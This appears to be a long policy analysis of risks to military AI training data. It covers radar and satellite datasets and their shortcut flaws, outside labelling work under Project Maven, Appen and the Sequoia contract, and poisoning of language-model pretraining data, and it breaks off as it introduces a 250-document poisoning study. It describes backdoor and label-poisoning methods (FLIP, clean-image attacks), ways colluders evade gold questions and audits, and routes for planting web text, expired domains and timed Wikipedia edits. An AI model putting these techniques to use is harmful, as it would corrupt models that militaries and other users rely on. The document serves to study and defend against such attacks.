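In January 2025, Liu and colleagues at NUDT presented ATRNet-STAR, which they hope will replace MSTAR as the field's standard test. They used a radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. They report 194,324 images. Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that this total counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

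| | MSTAR | xView | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | DARPA and AFRL (US) | Two US defence agencies | NUDT (China) |
| Date | 1990s | 2018 | 2025 |
| Sensor | Airborne radar | Satellite camera | Radar on a drone |
| Contents | 10 types of vehicle, mostly military | 60 classes, none specifically military | 40 types of civilian vehicle |
| Size | 14,557 images | 1,127 large images, over 1 million labelled objects | About 97,000 distinct images |
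| Setting | Grassland | Many regions | Five kinds of scene |
| Access | Public download | Public, for non-commercial use | Public download, raw radar data on request |

Eight people spent six months collecting the data, and 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months on the labels. The whole project took nearly two years. Liu and colleagues describe another Chinese collection, of eight military vehicles and an aircraft in a national defence park, but do not mark it as open.

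ATRNet-STAR reverses the usual relationship because Americans can now study data from a Chinese military university, as Shaya of Arizona State University has done. The data may also help American developers directly. Liu and colleagues found that networks first trained on ATRNet-STAR did better on other radar sets of vehicles and aircraft when only five examples of each type were available. But a US laboratory doing this would be trusting labels that a rival's military university controls.

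### Gaps in classes and viewing angles

Someone with a copy of a dataset can list what is not in it. A classifier trained only on MSTAR learns ten vehicle types, and unless its developers add a way to reject unfamiliar objects, it will label any other vehicle as one of those ten.

A model can also perform poorly on classes that are in its training data. xView has hundreds of thousands of examples of its most common classes but fewer than 1,000 of its rarest, according to *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025). But example counts alone don't show which classes a model will detect poorly. When Lam and colleagues trained a detector in three different ways, it scored between 61 and 67 percent on large aircraft but below 1 percent on pickup trucks, although xView contains over 1,000 pickups. They noted that the best-detected objects tended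 to be large and on uniform backgrounds, such as aircraft on runways.

An opponent could infer from these published scores that a pickup is a good choice for avoiding a detector trained on xView. The scores are a rough guide, because results also depend on how developers prepare the data. The score for construction sites rose from 2 to 17 percent when the team cut the training pictures to several sizes instead of one. A newer detector might also find pickups that the 2018 one missed.

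The height of the camera matters too. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) predicts that a model trained on xView would do well on images taken from very high altitudes but probably not on those taken at closer range. Consistent with that prediction, RAND's xView model often mistook a Jeep filmed from a drone for a building.

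For radar, the most important angle is the depression angle, which measures how steeply the radar points down. Most of the public MSTAR images have depression angles of 15 or 17 degrees, and some vehicles are missing at other angles. To measure how much such gaps reduce accuracy, Shaya trained networks on 230 ATRNet-STAR images of each vehicle type and tested them at angles not used in training. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent at that angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images at the angle nearest the test angle.

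A training dataset that lacks images from a certain angle for only some vehicles can be worse than one that lacks them for all vehicles. In another test, Shaya trained networks on all 40 types at 15 degrees but on only 30 of them at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, the networks correctly identified the other ten types 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when the training data had no 60-degree images. In nearly 90 percent of the images of those ten types, they misidentified the vehicle as one of the 30 types. Shaya's explanation is that the networks had learned to treat the look of a 60-degree image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30.

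An opponent with read access could find such gaps from the list of files, but would still have to get the radar to image the vehicle from one of the missing angles. The defender knows the angle of every image, so Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever a candidate vehicle has no training images from a similar angle. This needs no new model, but it takes analysts' time.

### Backgrounds that give away the answer

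The best-documented fault in MSTAR is that clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around a vehicle, helps to identify the vehicle. By 2004, researchers had reported that several recognition methods did well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared.

Shaya measured the effect with a modern network. In one test, Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128-pixel MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Shaya ran similar tests on ATRNet-STAR, some in familiar scenes and others with networks trained on sandstone and bare soil but tested on city, factory and woodland scenes.

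| What the network received | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99% | 91% | 23% |
| Background only | 73% | 63% | 7% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 99% | 87% | 31% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In new scenes, the networks did better without the outer background, so the background was misleading them. The size of the effect is less certain. On ATRNet-STAR, the square around the vehicle was 80 pixels wide, while the typical box around a vehicle measured 45 by 45, so more than two-thirds of the square was usually ground or shadow. The 63 percent for familiar scenes may also be too high, because the official split is random and puts nearly identical pictures of the same spot in both the training and test sets.

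The frame experiment shows that MSTAR's background contains the answer, but not that a network given the whole image relies on it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, tested this at NUDT. They divided each image into the vehicle (T), its radar shadow (S) and the clutter (C), and used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit among members of a team. For clutter, it is:

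φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Here v is the network's score for the correct vehicle when the image keeps only the regions in brackets and faint noise replaces the rest. Each term measures how much adding the clutter changes the score, and the fractions weight the terms to give the average over every order in which the three regions could be added.

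Across eight networks, background clutter accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total contribution. The network that relied on clutter most also had the highest test accuracy, 98 percent, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked it.

Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to contrast. In MSTAR, the contrast in brightness between a vehicle and the ground varies by vehicle type, and it does so in much the same way in the training and test images. When the team randomised this contrast, the networks relied less on clutter, but the larger ones still used the ground's texture.

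Training on more radar data did not solve the problem either. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a foundation model that NUDT researchers had trained on about 180,000 radar images. It identified 79 percent of MSTAR vehicles from the background alone, 6 percentage points more than the network in the table, which was first trained on ordinary photographs. The two scored the same on whole MSTAR images. Shaya tried only one way of adapting SARATR-X, and a different method might narrow the gap.

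An opponent could make little use of the shortcut in MSTAR, because the link between ground and vehicle is specific to one set of images from the 1990s. The more useful lesson is that a model trained on few kinds of terrain may fail on others. An opponent could guess that without the data, but the published tests show how much performance can drop.

### Planting false patterns in radar and satellite images

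A background that reveals the vehicle type works much like a backdoor, even when it arises by accident, and an attacker with write access could create one on purpose. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) did this to copies of MSTAR images, varying a single background pixel with the vehicle type in one version and the pattern of speckle, the natural graininess of radar images, across the whole background in another. The changes left the vehicles untouched and blended into the background clutter, so they would be hard to notice by eye. A publisher could make a pattern follow the vehicle type this closely, but a minor contributor probably could not, because it likely requires control over much of the dataset.

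Researchers have also used satellite images to plant backdoors in models. The 2022 survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* describes successful attacks on models that classify land use and road quality, and a less visible method of attacking models that label every part of an image.

These researchers altered their own copies, so their work is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the official versions of MSTAR or xView. Tampered data is more likely to come from reworked versions. RAND's reflector test used a version of MSTAR in which someone else had pasted the images onto larger backgrounds, and the xView version on Hugging Face consists of objects cut out of the original images. Anyone who reworks a dataset this way could introduce mistakes or deliberate changes.

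Developers can reduce the danger without knowing how an attacker altered the data. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that after a model had been trained on a poisoned public dataset, further training on a small amount of clean data from a trusted source greatly weakened the backdoor. The experiments used ordinary image classifiers, not radar classifiers. A radar developer might struggle to find clean data, because radar images are scarce, which is why public datasets are attractive in the first place.

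### The case for and against publishing

In *Poison in the Well*, Lohn (2021) credits the sharing of datasets, models and code with much of the rapid progress in machine learning, but warns that it also lets one poisoned resource affect many systems. Lohn, who also worked on the RAND study, recommends that the US government check the most critical resources and distribute them from a trusted source. He also wants the United States to keep its lead in creating and sharing such resources.

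MSTAR supports much of the case for openness. Researchers could use it to compare methods, and people outside the programme found its background problem. The NUDT team published its code, so American developers could use a Chinese analysis to improve their own models. A secret dataset collected in the same way would probably have had the same fault, with fewer people able to find it. But the field kept relying on MSTAR after the fault was found, and a score near 99 percent on it can still give buyers false confidence.

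The argument for restricting data is that publishing it lets opponents train better surrogate models, look for gaps and practise attacks at little cost. Restriction works less well when an opponent can collect similar data. About two dozen people produced ATRNet-STAR in less than two years, a project that a state could easily fund but most university groups could not. The Soviet-designed vehicles in MSTAR were also familiar to the armies that used them, so those armies learned more from its release about American radar images than about their own equipment.

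Publishers can also release only part of a collection. The organisers of the xView competition withheld the test images used for scoring. The public can download part of SAMPLE, while US agencies and their contractors can get all of it. Partial release gives outside researchers data to work with and keeps some images from opponents, but outsiders cannot check the withheld images.

How much these collections help an opponent depends on what fielded systems were trained on, and the use of MSTAR or xView in published research does not show that any system in service was trained on them. The satellite company Maxar put xView to one of the more practical uses. Its *Discovering pattern of life activity using machine learning* describes a model trained on xView that identified individual cars in Kabul over a period of time, which the company said saved analysts valuable time. This is the company's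 own account, and it does not establish that a military system used the model.

A force could use public images to choose a method and then train the final model on secret ones. An opponent who studied the public set would learn about the method, and perhaps the architecture, but could be wrong about the gaps in the final model's training data. Public data on civilian vehicles may be enough for choosing a method. *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research*, by Dungan, Ash and colleagues, describes a later AFRL release that contains 33 civilian vehicles and no military ones.

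## Labelling by outside workers in Project Maven, at Appen and under the Sequoia contract

US agencies decided which MSTAR and xView images to publish. Armed forces also hold unpublished, unlabelled images and recordings, and they often pay outside firms to label them. The firms' workers see some of this material and choose the labels that the forces' models learn from.

Data Center Knowledge describes a 25-year-old worker at Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that works largely for US intelligence and other federal agencies. He outlines hundreds of shapes a day on satellite images, including a Tu-160 heavy bomber parked on a Russian base. The outlines train a model to find such aircraft for a US intelligence agency. In Axios' *Neurodivergent workers' AI edge* (2024), the company's chief executive, Peter Kant, says people check the images before training and the model's answers afterwards.

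Labellers have read access to the images, so they can see the resolution, viewing angle and season. They also receive written instructions that list the client's categories and explain how to treat doubtful cases. An opponent may learn more from these instructions than from the images, because they show which of its vehicles the client is looking for and which the client treats as the same. Labellers also have write access to the labels, but they usually cannot change the images. Each worker normally handles only a small part of a dataset.

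Workers can sometimes guess a client's purpose without being told. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) recalls labelling satellite and aerial images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A client called GeoHIVE had asked for tortoises and solar panels, then began asking for border crossings, giving footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a desert as examples. Each set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents. Kauffman stopped after a few sets. Workers who looked into GeoHIVE found that it belonged to the satellite company Maxar, which had contracts with the US defence and homeland security departments, but Kauffman never learned who wanted the border crossings. A worker with the same objections could have kept working and deliberately mislabelled the images.

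### Google's Maven images on a crowd-work platform

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to detect objects in drone video automatically. Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, revealed Google's involvement and reported that Maven initially aimed to detect up to 38 categories of object. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google worked through a partner, ECS Federal, rather than contracting with the Pentagon directly, and under their terms neither company could issue a press release without the other's consent.

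The Intercept later reported that in October 2017 Google sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a platform that divides work into small tasks for people who sign up online. The images were wide-area motion imagery, which covers a large area at once so that analysts can follow many vehicles. Google used the labels to train its software to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. Over the next month, its engineers improved the instructions and the project began to show results.

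An account executive at CrowdFlower, by then renamed Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role. He said the workers had not known they were working for Google or the military, and that most clients stayed anonymous. The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the United States, and sites of this kind paid as little as $1 an hour. The Intercept did not establish where the workers who labelled the Maven images lived. Some could have been in Russia, but nobody has shown that any were.

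Google told Conger and Cameron that its Maven work used unclassified data, so the labellers probably saw no classified images. Hiding the client's name also gave some protection, because workers who do not know that a task is military have less reason to sabotage it. But hiding the name would not stop an intelligence service that suspected a military connection from telling its own people to sign up.

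An internal Google timeline obtained by The Intercept lists Air Force analysts as the main testers of the software from June 2018, about eight months after labelling began. Such tests can reveal that a model often confuses trucks with buildings, but would probably miss a backdoor.

### Appen's Somali recordings

The Australian company Appen recruits gig workers to produce and label text and speech data. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigated its military work in the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (February 2026). The reporters saw $17 million worth of contracts that US military agencies had awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020 for language projects.

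Two of the contracts mention Somali. Under one, Appen sold a database of Somali telephone conversations and transcriptions for building speech recognition systems. The other was for an Air Force research project on military uses of speech and audio technology. Little digital data exists in Somali, so a buyer has few alternatives to a company like Appen. Managers told the reporters that sanctions made it too difficult to recruit and pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. One of them, whom the reporters call Ismail, transcribed recordings in the Kakuma refugee camp at various times between 2015 and 2018 without knowing who the work was for.

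The reporters could not connect Ismail's transcriptions to a military contract, but they found that Appen had supplied language data under three subcontracts, worth $287,500 in all, for a system called the "tactical language interpreter". One of these, worth $145,000, mentions the Rivet Joint, a US Air Force plane that intercepts communications. The reporters could not establish whether the Air Force used the data to process intercepted speech, test a new capability or train the crew. Appen did not respond to requests for comment, and one military unit answered a freedom of information request with 720 fully redacted pages.

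Speech data is harder for a buyer to check than pictures of trees and buildings. Ismail said that inaccurate transcriptions were sent back to him, so someone was reviewing them. But a manager of the Somali teams recalled that they could find only an Italian-to-Somali dictionary, and that spelling and dialects varied. A reviewer could therefore easily mistake a deliberate change, such as a wrong place name, for a mishearing. A buyer with few Somali speakers would depend on Appen's reviewers to catch such changes.

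### Scale AI's public instruction files

In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large labelling company that also has Pentagon contracts, had been managing clients' projects in public Google Docs. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reporters reviewed 85 documents totalling thousands of pages, including training data and at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects. Anyone with the link could open the documents and edit some of them.

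The clients TechRepublic names as having had files exposed, Google, Meta and xAI, are all commercial companies, so the episode is not evidence that military files leaked. It does show how carelessly a labelling company can handle instructions. The editable files may have been the greater danger, because someone who changed one line of a manual could cause many honest workers to apply the same wrong label. Comparing the workers' answers would not reveal the error, since they would all agree.

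No one has publicly documented a case of sabotaged labels in a military model's training data. The Intercept and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported no tampering at CrowdFlower or Appen. This lack of reports is only weak evidence that no sabotage has occurred, because a deliberately false label looks just like a mistake, and an armed force that discovered sabotage might keep it secret.

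### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

The backdoor in the road-sign example needed altered pictures, which a labeller usually cannot add. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that changing only the labels can be enough to plant a backdoor. They considered a group of colluding workers on a platform like Mechanical Turk, where anyone can sign up and honest answers already contain many errors.

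Their method, FLIP, starts with a backdoored model that the attacker trains privately. The attacker puts the trigger on pictures of, say, trucks, labels them "deer", and saves the model's numbers at intervals during training. The attacker then searches for labels that would push a new model along the same path when attached to the original, unaltered pictures. For each saved point, the search tries to reduce this quantity:

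L = ‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Here θ is the model's parameters at the saved checkpoint, θ′ is the parameters after one training step on the altered pictures, and φ′ is the parameters after one step on the clean pictures with the attacker's labels. If L is zero, the labels have had the same effect as the altered pictures. The search produces mixed labels, such as 60 percent deer and 40 percent truck. A worker can submit only one answer, so the attacker picks the pictures where a wrong class's share exceeds the right class's by the most and changes their labels to the wrong class.

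Jha and colleagues changed 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, the image dataset that RAND also used. The model then gave the attacker's chosen answer on 99.4 percent of test images with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 1.8 percent. They report that the attack also works when the attacker does not know the full training data or the model's architecture.

The trigger in that test was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, which an enemy on the ground could not add to a satellite image. Jha and colleagues also used black-and-white patches in the four corners of a picture, and reported that this attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) repeated the attack with a single corner patch, and it succeeded only 32 percent of the time.

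*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a method that may suit a battlefield better. The attacker picks a feature that already appears in some training images and mislabels all of those images. A labeller might, for example, mark every launcher parked under a certain kind of netting as a lorry. An army that knew this could buy the netting and hide its launchers under it.

### Votes, test items and expert review

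Labelling companies expect honest mistakes and design their checks to catch them. A common check is to give each item to several workers and take the majority answer. Suppose that three randomly chosen workers label each image, that honest workers are always right, and that a share p of the workforce colludes on the same wrong label. The wrong label wins if exactly two of the three are colluders, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, with probability p³. Adding these gives:

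error rate = 3p² − 2p³

The table compares this with a five-worker vote and with a three-worker vote in which each honest worker has a 10 percent chance of choosing the colluders' label by mistake.

| Share of colluders | Three voters | Five voters | Three voters, with honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 19.1% |

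Voting works well against a few colluders if the honest workers are accurate. It works less well when an object is hard to identify, such as a launcher that looks like a lorry, because honest mistakes then add to the colluders' votes. Using five voters helps but takes two-thirds more labelling than using three.

The averages also assume that colluders attack every image, but they might do more damage by attacking only a few. If a dataset of 100,000 vehicle images included 200 of missile launchers, and colluders labelled every launcher as a lorry and everything else correctly, the dataset would be 99.8 percent accurate, but a model trained on it would never learn to report a launcher. An expert reviewing 1,000 images at random would expect to see only two launchers and would have about a 13 percent chance of seeing none. Reviewing the images labelled "launcher" would not help either, because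 the false labels would be among the images labelled "lorry".

Random assignment makes this hard. Colluders who made up 10 percent of the workforce would win the vote on only about six of the 200 launchers. But on many platforms workers choose their own tasks, so colluders could seek out the batches that contain launchers. If they made up 60 percent of the people labelling those batches, they would win the vote on about 65 percent of the launchers.

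Random assignment also makes FLIP harder to carry out, because the attack depends on carefully choosing which pictures to mislabel. Colluders who made up 10 percent of the workforce would win the vote on about 1,400 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures. That is more than the 1,000 labels Jha and colleagues changed, but the pictures would be a random selection.

Platforms also mix in test items, often called gold questions, whose answers the client already knows. A worker who gets too many wrong can lose access to the task. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that colluding workers can identify these items. A client has only a limited number of them, so they recur, and workers can recognise them by sharing what they have seen through a browser plug-in. The attack still works against various ways of randomising the test items, and the researchers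 tested it on data from a real platform.

Workers who used the plug-in spent more time on the test items it flagged, but they did not neglect the rest, and the overall quality of their work rose. Checco and colleagues were studying people who wanted to keep their jobs, but a saboteur with the same tool could answer every test item correctly and give false labels elsewhere. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes a related attack, in which malicious workers behave much like normal ones while increasing the error on items the attacker has chosen. It also proposes two defences that reduce the damage.

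Expert review of a sample, as used for xView, measures general accuracy well and does not depend on keeping test items secret. But a sample can easily miss a small number of targeted changes, and reviewing everything would take up the specialists' time that outside labelling was meant to save.

### Searching a finished dataset for false labels

A buyer can also use software to look for suspicious labels after the work is done. Several established methods train a model on the suspect data and look for examples that the model represents unusually. Dey and Islam found that this works poorly against FLIP, because training has already adjusted the model to fit the false labels. They compared each picture's label with those of the most similar pictures, using different models' representations to measure similarity. This check scored 0.546 with the poisoned model, barely above the 0.5 expected from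 guessing, and 0.967 with a public model that had never seen the dataset's labels.

Dey and Islam's best audit uses the public model DINOv2 to convert each picture into a list of numbers. It calculates an average for every class, leaving out the pictures furthest from the rest of their class, and flags any picture that is closer to another class's average than to its own. The defender deletes the most suspicious pictures and trains on the rest. Dey and Islam compared this audit with SPECTRE, the defence Jha and colleagues recommend, after FLIP had changed 3 percent of the labels.

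| Attacker's aim | Attack success with no defence | After SPECTRE, which deleted 20% of pictures | After the audit, which deleted about 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make trucks look like deer | 99.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Make dogs look like cats | 94.7% | 51.3% | 24.3% |

The audit also left about a quarter of the attacks working on two other pairs, cars read as trucks and cats read as dogs. A military saboteur would probably want to confuse similar things, such as a launcher and a lorry, so the results for dogs and cats are probably the better guide. Deleting pictures also does more harm when the class is rare. To find 90 percent of the false labels in the dog and cat test, the audit would have to delete 2,082 correctly labelled pictures. A force could send the flagged pictures to an expert instead, but Dey and Islam tested only deletion.

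When Dey and Islam let an attacker who knew about the audit choose labels it was unlikely to flag, the audit caught only 1.4 percent of them at a fixed rate of false alarms. But this left the attacker with fewer useful pictures to choose from. In another test, on pictures of dogs and cats, the backdoor worked about 24 percent of the time after the defender had deleted 5 percent of the data, roughly as often as when the attacker had ignored the audit. Dey and Islam caution that a more capable attacker could do better, because theirs did not redesign the whole attack.

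The audit adds only about 8 percent to the computation needed to train the model once. It is uncertain whether it would work for a military buyer, because DINOv2 learned from web pictures that resemble those in CIFAR-10. Dey and Islam did not test the method on satellite images, and they warn that it may fail on them.

### Sequoia and the move to specialised labellers

NGA took over Maven in 2022 and has since chosen a very different source of labels, the Sequoia contract. In September 2024 it invited bids for the contract, its largest labelling effort to date, which NGA (2024) valued at up to $708 million over as long as seven years. The labels are for Maven and other NGA and Defense Department programmes, including some that process language.

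NGA chose Enabled Intelligence for the Sequoia contract in September 2025. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* says the contract runs for three years, with an option for four more. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* lists BAE Systems, Whiteboard Federal, Vantor and others as partners. Vantor is the new name of Maxar's intelligence business, which owned the GeoHIVE service that Kauffman worked for. Neither account suggests that Sequoia will use anonymous online workers.

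The Sequoia contract's clearance and location rules are not public. The public notice, NGA's *SEQUOIA (Formerly known as AI/ML Data Labeling)* (2024), gives Springfield, Virginia, as the place of performance and directs bidders to a classified website for the terms. The rules may resemble the security language NGA published in September 2025 for a different procurement. There, NGA (2025) requires contractors who do Top Secret work involving sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence with extra limits on access, to hold active clearances and take a polygraph test if asked, and those who do Secret work to hold an active Secret clearance.

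Enabled Intelligence's job notices give more detail, although they may not match Sequoia's terms. The company requires annotators to be US citizens and to work in its office in Falls Church, Virginia, and pays them $20 to $24 an hour. Its *Data Annotation Quality Control Analyst* notice offers $23 to $27 an hour to the people who correct the annotators' work, who must also be eligible for a Top Secret clearance. The experts who make the final review need an active Top Secret clearance and at least five years' experience in analysing imagery or geospatial intelligence, according to *Geospatial Imagery Analysis SME- Quality Assurance Analyst II* (2026).

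The requirements are, sensibly, strictest for the final reviewers, since a corrupt one could change a correct label after everyone else had checked it. A corrupt annotator would have to get a false label past two other people. The company knows who its workers are, can see which of them made each type of error, and can keep the images in its own building. These protections make labelling more expensive, as its annotators earn at least 20 times the lowest rates on crowd-work sites. The rules also exclude most of the world's labellers, including many native speakers of languages such as Somali.

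Background checks reduce the chance of hiring a saboteur but do not show whether a label is right. Enabled Intelligence's contracts require accuracy of at least 95 percent, which would allow 5,000 errors in the imaginary dataset of 100,000 vehicles, enough to mislabel all 200 launchers. A separate accuracy requirement for each important class would give better protection, provided that experts identified the members of that class without relying on the labels. Neither NGA nor the company has said publicly whether Sequoia includes such a requirement.

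Enabled Intelligence is also starting to automate some of the work. In August 2026 it hired the AI company Seekr as a subcontractor for its national security programmes, including those for NGA. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Partner to Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, Seekr will build AI agents to speed up labelling and quality checks while keeping to the 95 percent standard.

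Jha and colleagues also tested labels supplied by a model. They took a model with an ordinary backdoor that worked 99.8 percent of the time, had it label clean pictures, and trained a second model on those labels. The backdoor worked in the second model only 0.2 percent of the time. They then designed a version of FLIP for this situation, which did pass the backdoor to the second model. An attacker who controlled a labelling agent might therefore need a specially designed attack to plant a backdoor, but could introduce ordinary false labels without one. A vote among several copies of the same agent would help little, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

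## Text planted on the web and the commercial language models militaries use

A military force that pays for data labels can choose the labeling firm and vet its workers, but it cannot choose the text used to train a commercial language model. The supplier trains the model largely on web pages published by strangers, and an opponent can also publish pages to try to influence the model.

### Commercial models on GenAI.mil

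In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal portal where its staff use commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon has cleared all three for sensitive unclassified information.

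In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that up to 2 million people a week were using the portal, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Before it opened, perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure, and *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) gives the number of heaviest users. The department has about 3 million workers, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

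Much of the work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. But the portal also supports more than 100,000 custom agents, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, often by operating other software. One agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut the time needed for a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

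The Pentagon had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district judge ruled against the government in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Despite the label, the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about tampering with its training data.

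Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI does not train its models on what staff type into ChatGPT Mil. This keeps military information out of later models, but it does not affect the web text that ChatGPT learned from before the military received the model.

### How web text reaches a model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers use much smaller sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. They usually select these examples privately, so an outsider has a better chance of planting text in the pretraining data.

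A large share of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A planted page or comment has to get through several steps to reach a model from there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for a comment that a stranger leaves on somebody else's page. They posted nothing on live websites. Instead, they put test comments into copies of archived pages and ran the copies through the public software behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

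P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(software keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13 percent of attempts would therefore succeed. Most fail at the first step, because only 3.4 percent of pages have comments. The filters then reject most of the remaining pages for being too short, too repetitive, not in English or badly written, but they do not check for malicious text. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5 percent of the time, not much less often than the 7.2 percent for pages with their original comments.

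The estimate may be too high because it counts pages that show comments, and some of those sites would block an automated poster. Commercial developers may also filter their training data differently. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a way to plant text because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load.

Developers can also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as a statement that one company's products are better than another's. Rewriting is therefore a poor defence against propaganda, which looks like ordinary opinion.

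Less common languages are probably easier to target because, as Graf and colleagues point out, an attacker needs fewer pages to make up a noticeable share of the text in such a language. Armed forces also have the least data of their own in these languages, as the Pentagon's purchases of Somali recordings showed.

### Expired web addresses and timed Wikipedia edits

Early poisoning researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could get altered data into a training set, and they studied what would happen next. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an attacker could do it.

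One attack exploited the way publishers released large image collections. To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, publishers released lists of web addresses with captions, and developers downloaded the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. If a domain's registration lapsed, anyone could buy the domain and replace the picture the caption described.

At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of the pictures in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of roughly 400 million and 700 million pictures. COYO-700M was exposed from the day of its release, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some of the pictures' web addresses had already expired.

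The team bought some of the expired addresses and logged the requests, without serving any pictures, to find out whether anyone still downloaded such collections. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the total. The replacements made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. With the $60, they could have replaced about 40 times as many pictures.

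The other way used Wikipedia. Many language models are trained on snapshots of the encyclopedia, not on the live site. At the time, Wikipedia made its English snapshots twice a month and copied the articles in a predictable order. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before an article was copied would stay in that snapshot for good.

Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without making any themselves, that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. In the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from about 1 to 25 percent and was usually higher than in English. They did not expect anyone to reach such levels, because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and bans abusive accounts. Those limits are less reassuring for a military worried about a few articles, such as those on one weapon or one disputed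 border, because an attacker would need only a few edits.

The team looked for signs that someone had used the expired-address method in two of the image collections and found none. It warned the maintainers of every collection it studied, and six collections then added file fingerprints, which let a developer detect a changed picture. It also advised Wikipedia to randomise the order of its snapshots or to hold each one back while trusted editors corrected it. The prices and percentages therefore apply to the web of 2022 and 2023, when a person with little money could have tampered with the training data of widely used models.

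### The 250-document study

Larger models train on more text, so if an attacker had to supply a fixed share of it, poisoning would become harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text, for a total of 72 models including repeats and variations.

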